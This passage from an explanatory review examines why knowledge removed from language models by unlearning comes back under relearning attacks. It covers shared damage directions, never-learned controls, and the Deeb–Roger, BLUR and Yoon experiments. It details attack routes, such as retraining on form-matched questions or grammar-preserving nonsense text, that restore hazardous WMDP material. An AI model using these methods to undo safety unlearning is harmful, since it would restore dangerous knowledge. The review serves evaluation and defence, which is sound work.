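| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With α = 0.5, a single example halves the error on every other item, and five examples remove 83 per cent of it. In squared error, which Stone and Jupp use, the reductions are 75 and 97 per cent. In this case, a few examples are enough to identify and remove the displacement that affected all the facts. The network does not relearn the held-out facts one by one, because their item-specific parts were never damaged.

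The formula has the same structure as Hinton and Plaut's ratio for several items, with α in place of 0.25. Their random 0/1 inputs have a cosine of 0.5, so their transfer of 0.25 is α². Under random noise, one factor of α comes from how closely the errors agree, and the other from how much each correction affects other items. When the damage lies along μ, the errors agree completely, so only the second factor remains. If the five new pairs in the 1987 experiment disturbed the old ones purely along a shared direction, ten retrained pairs would give a ratio of 0.91 instead of 0.77, but the actual damage was probably a mixture of random noise and a shared shift.

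Shared inputs alone do not ensure that the other items recover fully. Suppose α is again 0.5 but the damage is random noise in a very large network. Only half of each item's expected squared error then comes from the shared direction. Retraining on ten items removes about 45 per cent of the squared error on the others, and adding more examples cannot raise this above 50 per cent while their number remains small compared with the number of weights. The split between shared and item-specific error also explains some of the fading that Hinton and Plaut observed. At the start, held-out items improve 77 per cent as fast as retrained ones, because gradient descent corrects the shared error first. Later steps mostly correct errors specific to the retrained items, which does not help the others.

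At the other extreme, if the damage were confined to parts specific to each held-out item, the relearned items would be intact and retraining on them would change nothing. Spillover therefore depends on what fraction of the damage lies in directions shared by the relearn set and the held-out items. Network size affects spillover only by changing that fraction.

### How damage comes to lie in shared directions

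Training can easily cause damage along a single direction, which random noise would almost never do in a space with billions of dimensions. This is because training changes the weights through the inputs of its own examples, and those inputs also contain μ. In Palit and colleagues' model, a training step on a new fact moves the internal state of every old fact by an amount proportional to the overlap between their inputs, which is close to α. If the errors on the new facts agree, all the old states move together in one direction, but if the new facts call for widely different answers, the movements largely cancel. Palit and colleagues have also found such a common shift in transformers, the type of network behind language models.

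By this reasoning, unlearning should produce shared damage whenever it pushes many items towards the same outcome. RMU does this by design, since it steers the activations for all forget-set text towards one random vector. Gradient ascent pushes each item away from its own answer, and how similar those pushes are depends on the answers.

In real models, α can look very large. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) calculated the cosine between random pairs of internal states from language models. The average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the six models they present as representative. A few dominant directions account for much of this similarity, and the damage need not lie in them. Putting these averages straight into the formula would therefore be a mistake, because it would predict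 that one example repairs almost everything. Still, the assumption that inputs have nothing in common is plainly wrong for such models.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, recorded the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B while it processed the forget set, and ranked the directions of that activity by how much it varied along them. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning by gradient ascent changed the activity mainly along these directions, and retraining reversed those changes first, often by more than 90 per cent. Changes along the minor directions were much more likely to survive retraining.

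Their linear theory predicts this pattern. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that retraining has reversed along direction k is roughly

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activity along that direction and c is a constant. A direction with 100 times the variance recovers 100 times as fast. The theory assumes that the relearn set has the same dominant directions as the forget set, which is the condition for spillover in the calculation above.

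Xiao and colleagues also tested the idea by changing an unlearning method so that its training objective ignored the 32 most dominant directions, including the average activity. For comparison, they made another version that ignored 32 random directions. They then retrained each model on 80 per cent of a set of computer-security questions and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 25.9 to 31.6 per cent when the method had ignored the dominant directions, and from 19.9 to 37.6 per cent when it had ignored random ones. Ignoring the dominant directions therefore led to less relearning, whether measured by the gain or by the final score. When the method no longer treated the average activity, the closest counterpart to μ, separately, accuracy after relearning rose from 26.4 to 35.4 per cent on biology questions but barely changed on the security questions.

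These results support the idea that shared directions account for much of the spillover. The large improvements came from combining the new objective with an existing method that filters shared directions out of the gradients. Adding the new objective to RMU alone lowered accuracy on the security questions after relearning by only 0.7 percentage points, from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent.

### What nonlinearity may change

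Stone and Jupp warned that their results might not carry over to some kinds of nonlinear network, but a linear approximation can still be quite good for short fine-tuning runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, calculated the products between the gradients of many pairs of examples while fine-tuning two 8-billion-parameter language models. The products changed in size, but their pattern barely changed, with a cosine above 0.99 between the patterns at the start and later. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise found that the similarity between two examples' gradients stayed fairly stable in a network trained on handwritten digits.

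If the pattern stays fixed, the network behaves much like a linear unit whose inputs are the gradients, but the pattern may change. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) show in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that the approximation holds when a penalty keeps the weights close to their starting point. They also note earlier experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning departed from it. Unlearning may move a model far enough to change the pattern, and none of these studies examined unlearned models.

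Even where the approximation holds, the relevant α is the similarity between gradients, which can differ greatly from the similarity between inputs. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared the two for 500 pairs of sentences in a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and found that one was a poor predictor of the other. Two questions that look unrelated may therefore require similar changes to the weights.

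Nonlinear units can also block recovery. If damage pushes a unit into a range where its output no longer changes with its input, almost no gradient passes through it. Retraining then cannot correct the weights leading into it, even if every item used them.

Normalisation has the opposite effect. Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal states to a standard size. In Palit and colleagues' model, a large common displacement takes up most of that size, which shrinks the parts that distinguish one fact from another. Shared damage therefore does more harm than it would in a linear unit, and removing it restores more knowledge.

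Finally, a language model's answer depends on which word gets the highest score, so accuracy can jump or stay flat while the underlying error falls smoothly. Halving the error may restore many answers at once if the wrong words lead by a small margin, but none if they lead by a large one. A small margin also allows a simpler explanation of recovery, that the unlearning was so shallow that any small disturbance of the weights could undo it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes this from a directed return through features that the forgotten and retrained items share.

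## Is it recovered memory or ordinary generalisation?

Retraining can improve a held-out item even in a network with no memory of it, as the blank network near the start showed. The improvement can even be larger than in a damaged network. Relearning A after the first kind of damage raised C's output from 0 to 2, while learning A in the blank network raised it from 0 to 2.67, closer to the target of 3. The blank network gained more because A needed a larger correction there.

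Giving C a target of −3 would separate the two effects. Lowering the fourth weight by 3 would still leave C's output 3 too low, and relearning A would still reduce that error from 3 to 1, because the error comes from the damage. In the blank network, learning A would still raise C's output to 2.67, so the error would grow from 3 to 5.67.

Generalisation alone can greatly raise an image classifier's accuracy. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests classifiers labelled "Retrained", which apparently means they were trained without one class of images. At first they recognised none of the images in that class. One relearning attack then raised their accuracy on it to an average of 70 per cent, ranging from 39 to 86 depending on the class. If these classifiers had never seen the class, an unlearned classifier that reached 70 per cent under the same attack would not be evidence of leftover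 memory.

The held-out score counts as recovery only if it exceeds both its value before retraining and the score of a never-learned network after the same retraining. Final scores are safer to compare than gains because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, gains are hard to interpret when unlearning methods leave models with different starting scores. They therefore compared unlearned models with almost equal accuracy on the forget set, and the models trained with their new objective still scored lower after retraining.

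Training a network that never learned the facts is easy in a small simulation but usually too expensive for a large language model. Researchers have mostly avoided this expense by choosing facts that nobody could guess from one another, so that a model that never learned them should score no better than chance.

### Hidden units and spare weights

Atkins and Murre argued that earlier explanations had not properly separated recovery from generalisation. In *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, they retrained networks on part of a learned set and measured how far the weights as a whole moved back towards their values after the original learning. Items left out of the retraining recovered without generalisation in networks with hidden units (units in a middle layer), but not in networks without them.

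When Atkins and Murre varied the conditions of learning, the amount of recovery changed along with how far the weights moved back. This correlation is better evidence than the movement alone, because the weights of a linear network can move back even when relearning makes a particular held-out item worse.

Their result for networks without hidden units seems to conflict with Stone and Jupp's theorems, which prove recovery in such networks. The number of items may explain the difference, since the theorems assume no more items than weights. Stone and Jupp conclude that when there are far more items than weights and all the items follow one rule, retraining would reduce the held-out error even if the network had never learned anything before. They say Atkins and Murre's work implies a similar conclusion.

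A middle layer adds weights, which lets a network store many items that follow no rule. Hinton and Plaut's network had a middle layer and learned all 100 pairs. Without that layer, each output unit would have had only ten weights and a bias, far too few to fit 100 random targets. So the contrast Atkins and Murre found may have more to do with the number of items per weight than with hidden units themselves.

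Stone and Jupp argue that a small set of items allows no generalisation. This holds on average for random items, but not for every set. The toy network has fewer facts than weights, and it still generalises from A to C. The never-learned control is therefore worth running even when the items look independent.

### Scrambled keyboards

Experimenters cannot erase what people already know, but they can teach them arbitrary material. Stone, Hunkin and Hornby (*Nature*, 2001) taught people the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard and found that relearning some positions brought back others. People recovered less in a control condition where they learned new associations instead, as Stone and Jupp's fourth theorem predicts.

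This control makes it unlikely that the improvement came only from practising at a keyboard again, but it may not rule out guessing by elimination. Someone who knows 13 of the letter positions on a 26-key keyboard has only 13 keys left to choose from for the other letters, which doubles the chance of a lucky guess. The never-learned control would be a group that was taught the same positions the others relearned but had never learned the rest.

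Atkins (2001), in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?*, reached the opposite conclusion about people. The paper compares two families of memory models. Optimisation models, such as multi-layer networks, adjust their weights to improve performance on a whole set of items, and predict that relearning some items will help the others. Additive models store each item separately. Atkins tested four of these (a Hebbian network and the psychological models CHARM, MINERVA 2 and SAM), and all predicted that relearning some items would harm the rest. A Hebbian network strengthens connections between units that are active together, whether or not its answer is already right. Relearning some items therefore makes them stronger in the shared weights, where they interfere more with the others. A new study broadly supported the additive models.

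Stone and Jupp acknowledged in 2008 that human studies have produced conflicting results, and suggested that differences in materials and procedures might be responsible. For example, some studies test recall and others only recognition. Psychologists have also found an opposite effect, part-set cueing inhibition, in which seeing part of a learned list makes people worse at recalling the rest. In one exception, people recalled a row of words better when some of the words appeared as cues in their original places than when the cues appeared elsewhere. Stone and Jupp note that this fits the keyboard result, since letters on a keyboard also have places, but that it has no obvious counterpart in network models. The keyboard experiment may therefore have worked partly because of something the theorems do not describe.

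Experiments on directed forgetting, in which people learn a list and are then told to forget it, resemble unlearning more closely. In *Part-list reexposure and release of retrieval inhibition*, showing people at least half of the forgotten list again reduced the forgetting, but showing them a quarter did not. Only the items people saw again seemed to come back. Together, the human studies do not show that spillover to other items is a general feature of memory.

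### Facts that give no clue to one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, brought the question to language models. They began by defining what it would mean to remove a fact. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model whose training data gave the other year. In symbols,

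I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the set of weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the set of weights afterwards. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger proposed unlearning a set of independent facts, splitting them at random, retraining the model on one part and measuring its accuracy on the other. If the held-out facts return, their answers must have been in the weights, because the facts used for retraining give no information about them. Failure to recover the held-out facts does not prove that they are gone, because a different attack might still recover them.

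Deeb and Roger used four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Dataset | Content | Source of the model's knowledge | Basis for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Pretraining | One date says little about another |
| MMLU | General exam questions | Pretraining | Relearned and held-out questions come from different subject groups |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and computer security | Pretraining | No near-duplicates or questions testing a shared skill |
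| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | A computer chose the names and years at random |

The filter for WMDP-Deduped kept only 785 of 3,260 questions. Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. Deeb and Roger retrained on four parts, 628 questions in all, and tested on the fifth, then repeated this with a different part held out.

Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and three unlearning methods. The first was RMU. The second, gradient difference, combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The third trained the model on statements of wrong answers. The main comparison used the strongest unlearning that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5 per cent.

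RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the forget set considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining, accuracy on held-out facts from pretraining returned almost to its original level with all three methods. Deeb and Roger summarise this as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

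The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for facts from pretraining. Retraining the original model as well is a useful precaution, because any general benefit from training on multiple-choice questions should then raise both accuracies. But each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still score 25 per cent by guessing. If the original model scored 80 per cent, that would be a recovery rate of 31 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would mean an accuracy of about 70 per cent. That is 83 per cent of the way from guessing to the original model's score, so most of the knowledge came back by either measure.

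### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

The invented birthdays gave a different result for two of the three methods, whose recovery rates were below 35 per cent. RMU's rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. If so, testing a method on invented facts added by fine-tuning could make it look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining. However, they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts and left the generality of the contrast to later work.

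Only the birthdays allowed a direct never-learned control. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented people, retrained it in the same way and tested it on the held-out birthdays. It scored 31.2 per cent. Some of the excess over 25 per cent may be luck, since they tried several learning rates and reported the best result. If the original model scored 95 per cent on the birthdays, the control model's score would be a recovery rate of 33 per cent, even though it had never learned them. A recovery rate just below 35 per cent may therefore mean that almost nothing came back.

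The strength of the evidence therefore varies with the dataset and the method. For facts from pretraining, recovery was strong with every method, but the claim that retraining taught the model nothing about the held-out facts depends on how Deeb and Roger chose the questions. The claim is quite convincing for the dates. For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 hardly helps with the question of whether Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978. The claim is less convincing for exam questions, where general reasoning can eliminate some of the answers. The clearest evidence of recovered memory comes from RMU on the birthdays, where recovery was high and the control shows that generalisation contributed little.

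Small flaws in a dataset can also change the conclusion. An earlier version of the birthday set accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and Deeb and Roger did recover the facts after unlearning when they used it. After a reviewer's question led them to the duplicates, they replaced these with unique names. Retraining then no longer recovered most of the facts after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates would matter so much.

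Later researchers have adopted the split and raised doubts about tests that lack its safeguards. Xiao and colleagues used it in their experiments on dominant directions, with the dates as well as the biology and security questions. *Erase or Hide?* also kept the relearned and held-out facts separate, but different questions about the same person may still provide clues to each other.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that some tests give a model so much new information that they reteach it what it was supposed to have forgotten. They recommend tests that add as little information as possible. They also found that many evaluations rely on spurious correlations, and concluded that current evaluations may overstate or understate the success of unlearning. Deeb and Roger address the reteaching problem by controlling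 the content of the relearn set rather than its size. They can use 628 examples because those examples should reveal nothing about the held-out facts. If the facts are not independent, a relearn set that large would reveal more about the held-out facts than a smaller one.

The same question arises in benign relearning. Yoon and colleagues say that, ideally, training on harmless data would not produce the forgotten content in a model retrained from scratch without that content. Researchers who have such a model can test this rather than assume it, as *UNO* did for image generators.

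### Did the model only regain the habit of answering?

An unlearned model may fail a question because it has stopped answering that kind of question properly. For example, it might avoid the topic or always choose the same letter on multiple-choice questions. Retraining on a few hundred examples would correct this, and the correct answers to the held-out questions would then return together.

This objection is a weaker case against recovered memory than it seems, because a habit of answering does not supply the right answer to a question that nobody could guess. The never-learned model in Deeb and Roger's control had the same practice with birthday questions, and it reached only 31.2 per cent. If restoring a habit brings back correct answers, then the model still had the knowledge that those answers require. The objection suggests that unlearning damaged the model's general willingness or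 ability to answer, without affecting the individual facts.

This probably explains part of the recovery after severe unlearning. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 per cent, no better than guessing. Retraining on some of the dates still produced high accuracy on the others. Much of that recovery may have come from restoring the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all.

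Another of their experiments tested whether facts could return when the habit was intact. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, until it scored 98 per cent. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The retain set was other invented birthdays, so the model had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving everyone else's. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the hidden birthdays but was still 82 per cent on the retained ones.

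This model could clearly still answer birthday questions. When Deeb and Roger retrained it on some of the hidden birthdays, its accuracy on the rest rose to 83 per cent, about the same as for the birthdays it had never hidden. Retraining must therefore have reversed something more specific than a general refusal to answer. But the frozen layers guaranteed that the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger also say it is unclear how well the result applies to facts a model hides in more natural circumstances.

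More recently, *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) controlled for practice with the individual question. The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. It compared three training histories for each fact. The model either learned the correct answer, saw the name and the answer equally often but never together, or learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the models were then trained on the same unrelated material, which made them partly forget, and finally trained on the correct fact.

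Facts that a model had learned correctly came back faster, needing about 0.7 fewer weight updates than facts whose name and answer it had seen only separately. That difference is roughly 18 per cent of the updates needed for a completely new fact. Practice with a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so familiarity with the question does not seem to explain the faster relearning, although the wrong answer may have interfered with the right one and masked a small benefit. The correctly learned facts also still scored somewhat better before relearning, but they came back faster even after Zhou adjusted for this.

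In Zhou's experiment, the model relearned each fact by itself, so the experiment measured savings and does not show that one fact brings back another. It does show that a trace of a particular association can outlast much of the model's ability to produce it. Zhou also cites Lee and colleagues (2025), who made a previously capable model behave like one that had never been exposed to the capability. The previously capable model still recovered faster.

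## What must the retraining examples share with the lost knowledge?

In benign relearning, the relearn set contains none of the lost content, but it may still have to resemble that content. Researchers have proposed three possible similarities: words that used to occur alongside the lost ones, a shared topic, or a shared sentence form. For models that have unlearned a set of similar questions, the evidence is strongest for sentence form. In some other systems topic matters more, and the difference seems to depend on which part of the model the unlearning damaged.

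### Words that used to occur together

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 until it could recite an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then used unlearning to stop it. They retrained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which a chatbot had written and which contained no text from the excerpt. They then gave the model the first halves of 15 short passages and compared its continuations with the novel. After retraining, the continuations were much closer to the original, especially if the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO, and some matched it word for word.

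Unlearning makes every word of a forgotten passage less likely, but Hu and colleagues suspected that it leaves the links between the words in place. If retraining restores one part of a passage, the part that used to follow it may come back too.

To test this, they trained a model on lists of common first names and planted the pair "Anthony Mark" in some of them. They made the model unlearn those lists until it never produced the pair, then retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so the retraining data never included "Mark". They then gave the model 100 shuffled lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often it produced the pair.

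| Weight updates in retraining | Pair planted once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Hu and colleagues concluded that recovery depends on how strongly the relearn set correlates with the lost content. But the repetitions also gave the model more practice at producing the pair, so the test does not separate the effect of a stronger correlation from that of a stronger memory.

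They also varied the retraining text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so only 9 per cent of the time, no more often than gibberish. Lists of English female names did slightly better, at 20 per cent. It seems that training on the correlated word was not enough, and that "Anthony" had to appear in a context like the one used in the test.

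A further experiment shows that such recovery need not be new learning. Hu and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. They made a model unlearn ten of the authors, then retrained it on questions that mentioned only one book by each. After 30 updates, the model could again name another book for 40 per cent of the authors, though this fell to 20 per cent after 60 updates. The same training taught none of the other titles to a model that had never seen the authors.

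### Do closer topics restore more?

The Harry Potter facts and the excerpt involved the same characters, so their shared topic was a natural explanation for the recovery. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing retraining texts on different topics in a benchmark called BLUR. They tested knowledge of Harry Potter, the dangerous material in WMDP, and facts about 200 famous people. For each, they prepared retraining texts of high, medium and low relevance. The low-relevance text was always lorem ipsum, the meaningless imitation of Latin used as filler in page designs.

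BLUR measures recovery by comparing an answer with the one the model gave before unlearning. It takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both, in the same order, and divides its length by the original answer's length. The table gives the scores for models unlearned by gradient ascent.

| Forgotten knowledge | Before retraining | High relevance | Medium relevance | Lorem ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
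| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 (Harry himself) | 0.35 (wizards and magic) | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 (background to some of the questions) | 0.17 (college biology) | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 (films and celebrities) | 0.27 (car brands) | 0.16 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues made nine comparisons, covering three unlearning methods and three bodies of knowledge. The most relevant text gave the highest score in eight of them, and moderately relevant text scored higher than lorem ipsum in all nine. They concluded that relevance can affect how well relearning works.

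The results for famous people already fit this conclusion poorly. Car brands don't seem close to celebrities as a topic, but text about car brands restored facts about celebrities almost as well as text about films and celebrities did. After unlearning with NPO, it restored them slightly better.

Some of the closest text's advantage may also have come from reteaching. The high-relevance passages about Harry Potter give his date of birth, and one of the test questions asks for his birthday. None of the models had a counterpart that had never learned the knowledge, because all of them had acquired it in pretraining.

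### Equal training for every relearn set

Yoon and colleagues found two further problems in the comparison. BLUR trained each model for a fixed number of passes through its relearn set, but the sets differed in size, so the larger ones produced more weight updates. Recovery also rises and falls during retraining, as it did with the book titles, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak.

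They repeated the experiment with the same number of updates for every relearn set within a given body of knowledge: 30 for Harry Potter, 9 for WMDP and 4 for the famous people. They measured recovery after every update and reported the best score. Most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. Medium-relevance text often did nearly as well as high-relevance text, and for Harry Potter even lorem ipsum came close to both.

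Unlike the final score, the best score during retraining measures what an attacker could get by checking the model repeatedly and stopping at the right moment. Someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary reasons would not stop at the peak. The best score also favours relearn sets whose results fluctuate. But using an equal number of updates is a clear improvement, and it is enough to cast doubt on BLUR's ranking by topic.

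Yoon and colleagues suggested that sentence form might explain the scores better. They measured it by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

"Cat" becomes "cart" with one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. For Harry Potter, the high-, medium- and low-similarity sets scored 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 against the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues argue that all three sets worked about equally well because their scores were so close.

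These figures are weak evidence that sentence form matters. Lorem ipsum has no English grammar, so a score of 0.18 can hardly indicate a shared sentence form. Any two unrelated texts would probably score about the same. For WMDP and the famous people, similarity and relevance fall in the same order, so either could explain the results. The main evidence for sentence form comes from an experiment that directly compared the effects of form and topic.

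### The same author or the same question?

For this experiment, Yoon and colleagues again used TOFU, which has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned all 4,000 answers and made it unlearn ten of the authors. Each test question describes one of these ten, usually by date and place of birth, and asks for the person's full name. One question describes an author born in Kuwait City, whose name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

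They compared two relearn sets:

- The topic set contains all the other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born or which awards an author has won.
- The form set asks for full names, just as the test does, but only of authors the model was supposed to remember.

The form set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the topic set. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the author's exact full name.

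The form set restored more names than the topic set after all three unlearning methods tested (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the form set brought names back within a few updates, while the topic set restored none however long retraining lasted. SCRUB removed the names soonest, but the form set could restore all of them. In one comparison, the share of names restored by the form set was 20 per cent after 11 updates, 80 per cent after 23 and 70 per cent after 47, while the topic set stayed at zero. The pattern was the same whether unlearning changed all the model's weights or only a small set of added ones.

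Yoon and colleagues also gave both relearn sets to a model that had never learned the ten authors, a control that the BLUR comparison lacked. That model produced none of the authors' names at any stage, so the recovery depended on the original learning.

Retraining on the topic set failed, which is surprising because the set contains the missing names. Its questions include the author's name, and many of its answers repeat it. But these questions ask for a fact about a named author, whereas the test requires the model to supply the name when given facts. Retraining on the topic set gives the model practice at repeating a name already in the question, and the never-learned model could not answer the test questions after this practice either.

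The two relearn sets therefore differ in task as well as wording. The form set uses the phrasing of the test questions and, like them, asks for a name given a description. The experiment clearly shows that sharing an author is not enough, but it does not show whether the form set works because of its wording or its task.

This makes the two TOFU studies easier to reconcile. Hu and colleagues recovered book titles by retraining on other material about the same authors. Shared topic may not fully explain their result, because the relearn set mentioned one book by each author and they tested the model on others, so the questions were probably similar in form too.

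### How unlearning can suppress the phrasing

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues compared how the unlearned models processed each set of questions. For each set, they averaged the models' internal states at the last word of each question, and separately averaged the gradients. By both measures, the form set was much closer to the test questions than the topic set was, with all three unlearning methods. The form set called for weight changes more like those the test questions called for, and it restored more knowledge, as the earlier analysis of gradient alignment would predict.

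Unlearning a question also seems to do the most damage to other questions with similar syntax, according to earlier work reported in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025). For instance, unlearning when the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born might affect the model's answer to when Donald Trump was born. This fits the theory, because the product of two items' gradients is the same in either order. If unlearning one question damages another, retraining on the second should help to restore the first, provided the gradients have not changed too much in between.

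Yoon and colleagues then divided the words of each answer into a template and keywords. In "The author's full name is Xin Lee Williams", the name is the keyword and the rest is the template. They calculated

loss ratio = average loss on template words / average loss on keywords

where the loss on a word is high if the model considers it unlikely. A ratio above 1 means that unlearning has suppressed the phrasing more than the name. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning and fell again when they retrained the model on the form set.

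They say the imbalance arises because the name questions all look alike and their answers tend to begin the same way, so unlearning repeatedly suppresses the same few words. The names all differ, so the changes that suppress them do not add up in the same way. In terms of the earlier calculation, the template is a direction that many items share, and much of the damage lies along it. A few examples with the same template are enough to undo that part of the damage for every item.

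If this is right, a model that cannot begin its answer may still be able to finish it. Yoon and colleagues tested this without retraining. They gave the unlearned model the question and the opening of the correct answer, up to the point where the name should come. The model supplied the right name about 90 per cent of the time at every stage of unlearning they tested. This is stronger evidence than the loss ratio because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result.

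The same reasoning can explain the Anthony experiment. Retraining made "Anthony" more likely in those lists, and because "Anthony" was the word that led to "Mark", it made "Mark" more likely too. The explanation from correlated words and the one from sentence form therefore largely coincide, since in both cases retraining restores the words that used to lead up to the answer.

Training a model to reply that it does not know is an even clearer case, because its replies to all the forgotten questions then begin the same way. Yoon and colleagues found that two methods of this kind suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but retraining on the form set then restored nearly all of them within a few updates.

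*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a more general theory, in which retraining text restores knowledge if its gradients favour answers containing that knowledge over answers that lack it. This condition does not require the texts to share a topic, although the theory was meant to explain recovery from related topics. The theory covers methods such as gradient ascent and NPO when they are applied to knowledge gained through fine-tuning, as in the TOFU experiment. It does not cover RMU or knowledge from pretraining.

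### Paraphrasing the questions before unlearning

If uniform phrasing makes unlearning easy to reverse, varied phrasing should make reversal harder. Yoon and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rewrite the questions in the forget set in many ways, which they call syntactic diversification. One rewritten question mentions that someone born in Kuwait City on a certain date later became a known author, and asks who it was. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or were too similar to each other. This lowered the similarity between the forget set and the form set from 0.45 to 0.22.

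They then unlearned the paraphrased questions by gradient ascent and retrained the model on the same form set as before. After 50 steps of unlearning, no names came back at any point during retraining. The loss ratio settled near 1, so the model had lost the names about as thoroughly as the phrasing. Supplying the opening of the answer no longer helped much, producing 30 per cent of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none after more steps. Paraphrases from Llama 3, a smaller model whose weights are public, worked nearly as well as those from GPT-4o.

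The method also did less harm to other knowledge, because the model needed fewer steps to forget the names. On questions about the remaining invented authors, a combined score for answer quality rose from 0.16 with the original forget set to 0.31 with the paraphrases. The score rose from 0.40 to 0.49 on questions about real authors and hardly changed on general facts. The unlearning was still very destructive. With the paraphrased set, the model gave correct answers about the authors it was meant to remember an average probability of only 0.06.

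This experiment helps separate the effect of wording from the effect of task. The paraphrased questions and the form set both ask the model to find a name from a description, so if sharing that task were enough for recovery, the form set should have kept working. But the paraphrases may also have made the unlearning more thorough in general, since the model had to lose each name in response to a wider range of questions.

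The defence has so far been tested only against a weak attack. Yoon and colleagues changed the wording of the forget set and then retrained on questions in the old wording. An attacker who guessed that the developer had used paraphrases could retrain on equally varied questions about other people. The answer openings did not bring out the names, which is a good sign, but it does not show whether the defence would withstand that attack.

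### How far does the evidence for sentence form extend?

TOFU is unusually favourable to an explanation based on phrasing, because its questions are synthetic and repetitive. The success rates are also all multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests that the main test used only ten names. Yoon and colleagues therefore also ran two experiments on knowledge from pretraining.

For the first, they used gradient ascent to make a Llama 2 model unlearn Harry Potter, then tested it on ten trivia questions. The topic set consisted of BLUR's passages about the series, and the form set contained similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday. The topic set had little effect, although it contained at least partial answers to five of the ten test questions. The form set raised the scores a lot, sometimes above their level before unlearning.

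That last result calls for caution, because a model cannot recover more knowledge than it had, so a score above the original must partly reflect something else. GPT-4o graded the answers by how well they addressed the question, and the form set gave the model practice at answering trivia questions clearly, while the topic set was continuous prose. The study did not test a model that had never learned the material, so it is unclear how much of the improvement this practice could explain.

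The second experiment used a passage about two enzymes, ACE and ACE2, from a scientific review in the WMDP forget set. One relearn set kept the passage's grammar but replaced the informative words with nonsense, so that an enzyme might belong to a "family of stalactites". The other copied the form of the test questions but used unrelated terms. The nonsense passage almost completely restored the answers after about 24 updates, while the imitation questions restored much less.

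This result supports Yoon and colleagues' view that the relearn set needs to resemble the text the model unlearned, rather than the questions used to test it. It also makes it less likely that practice at answering questions explains the result. But the nonsense passage still mentioned ACE and its two human forms, and it kept phrases such as "is widely expressed and is found on the surface of". The imitation questions contained nothing so specific, so the topic words may have contributed to the difference.

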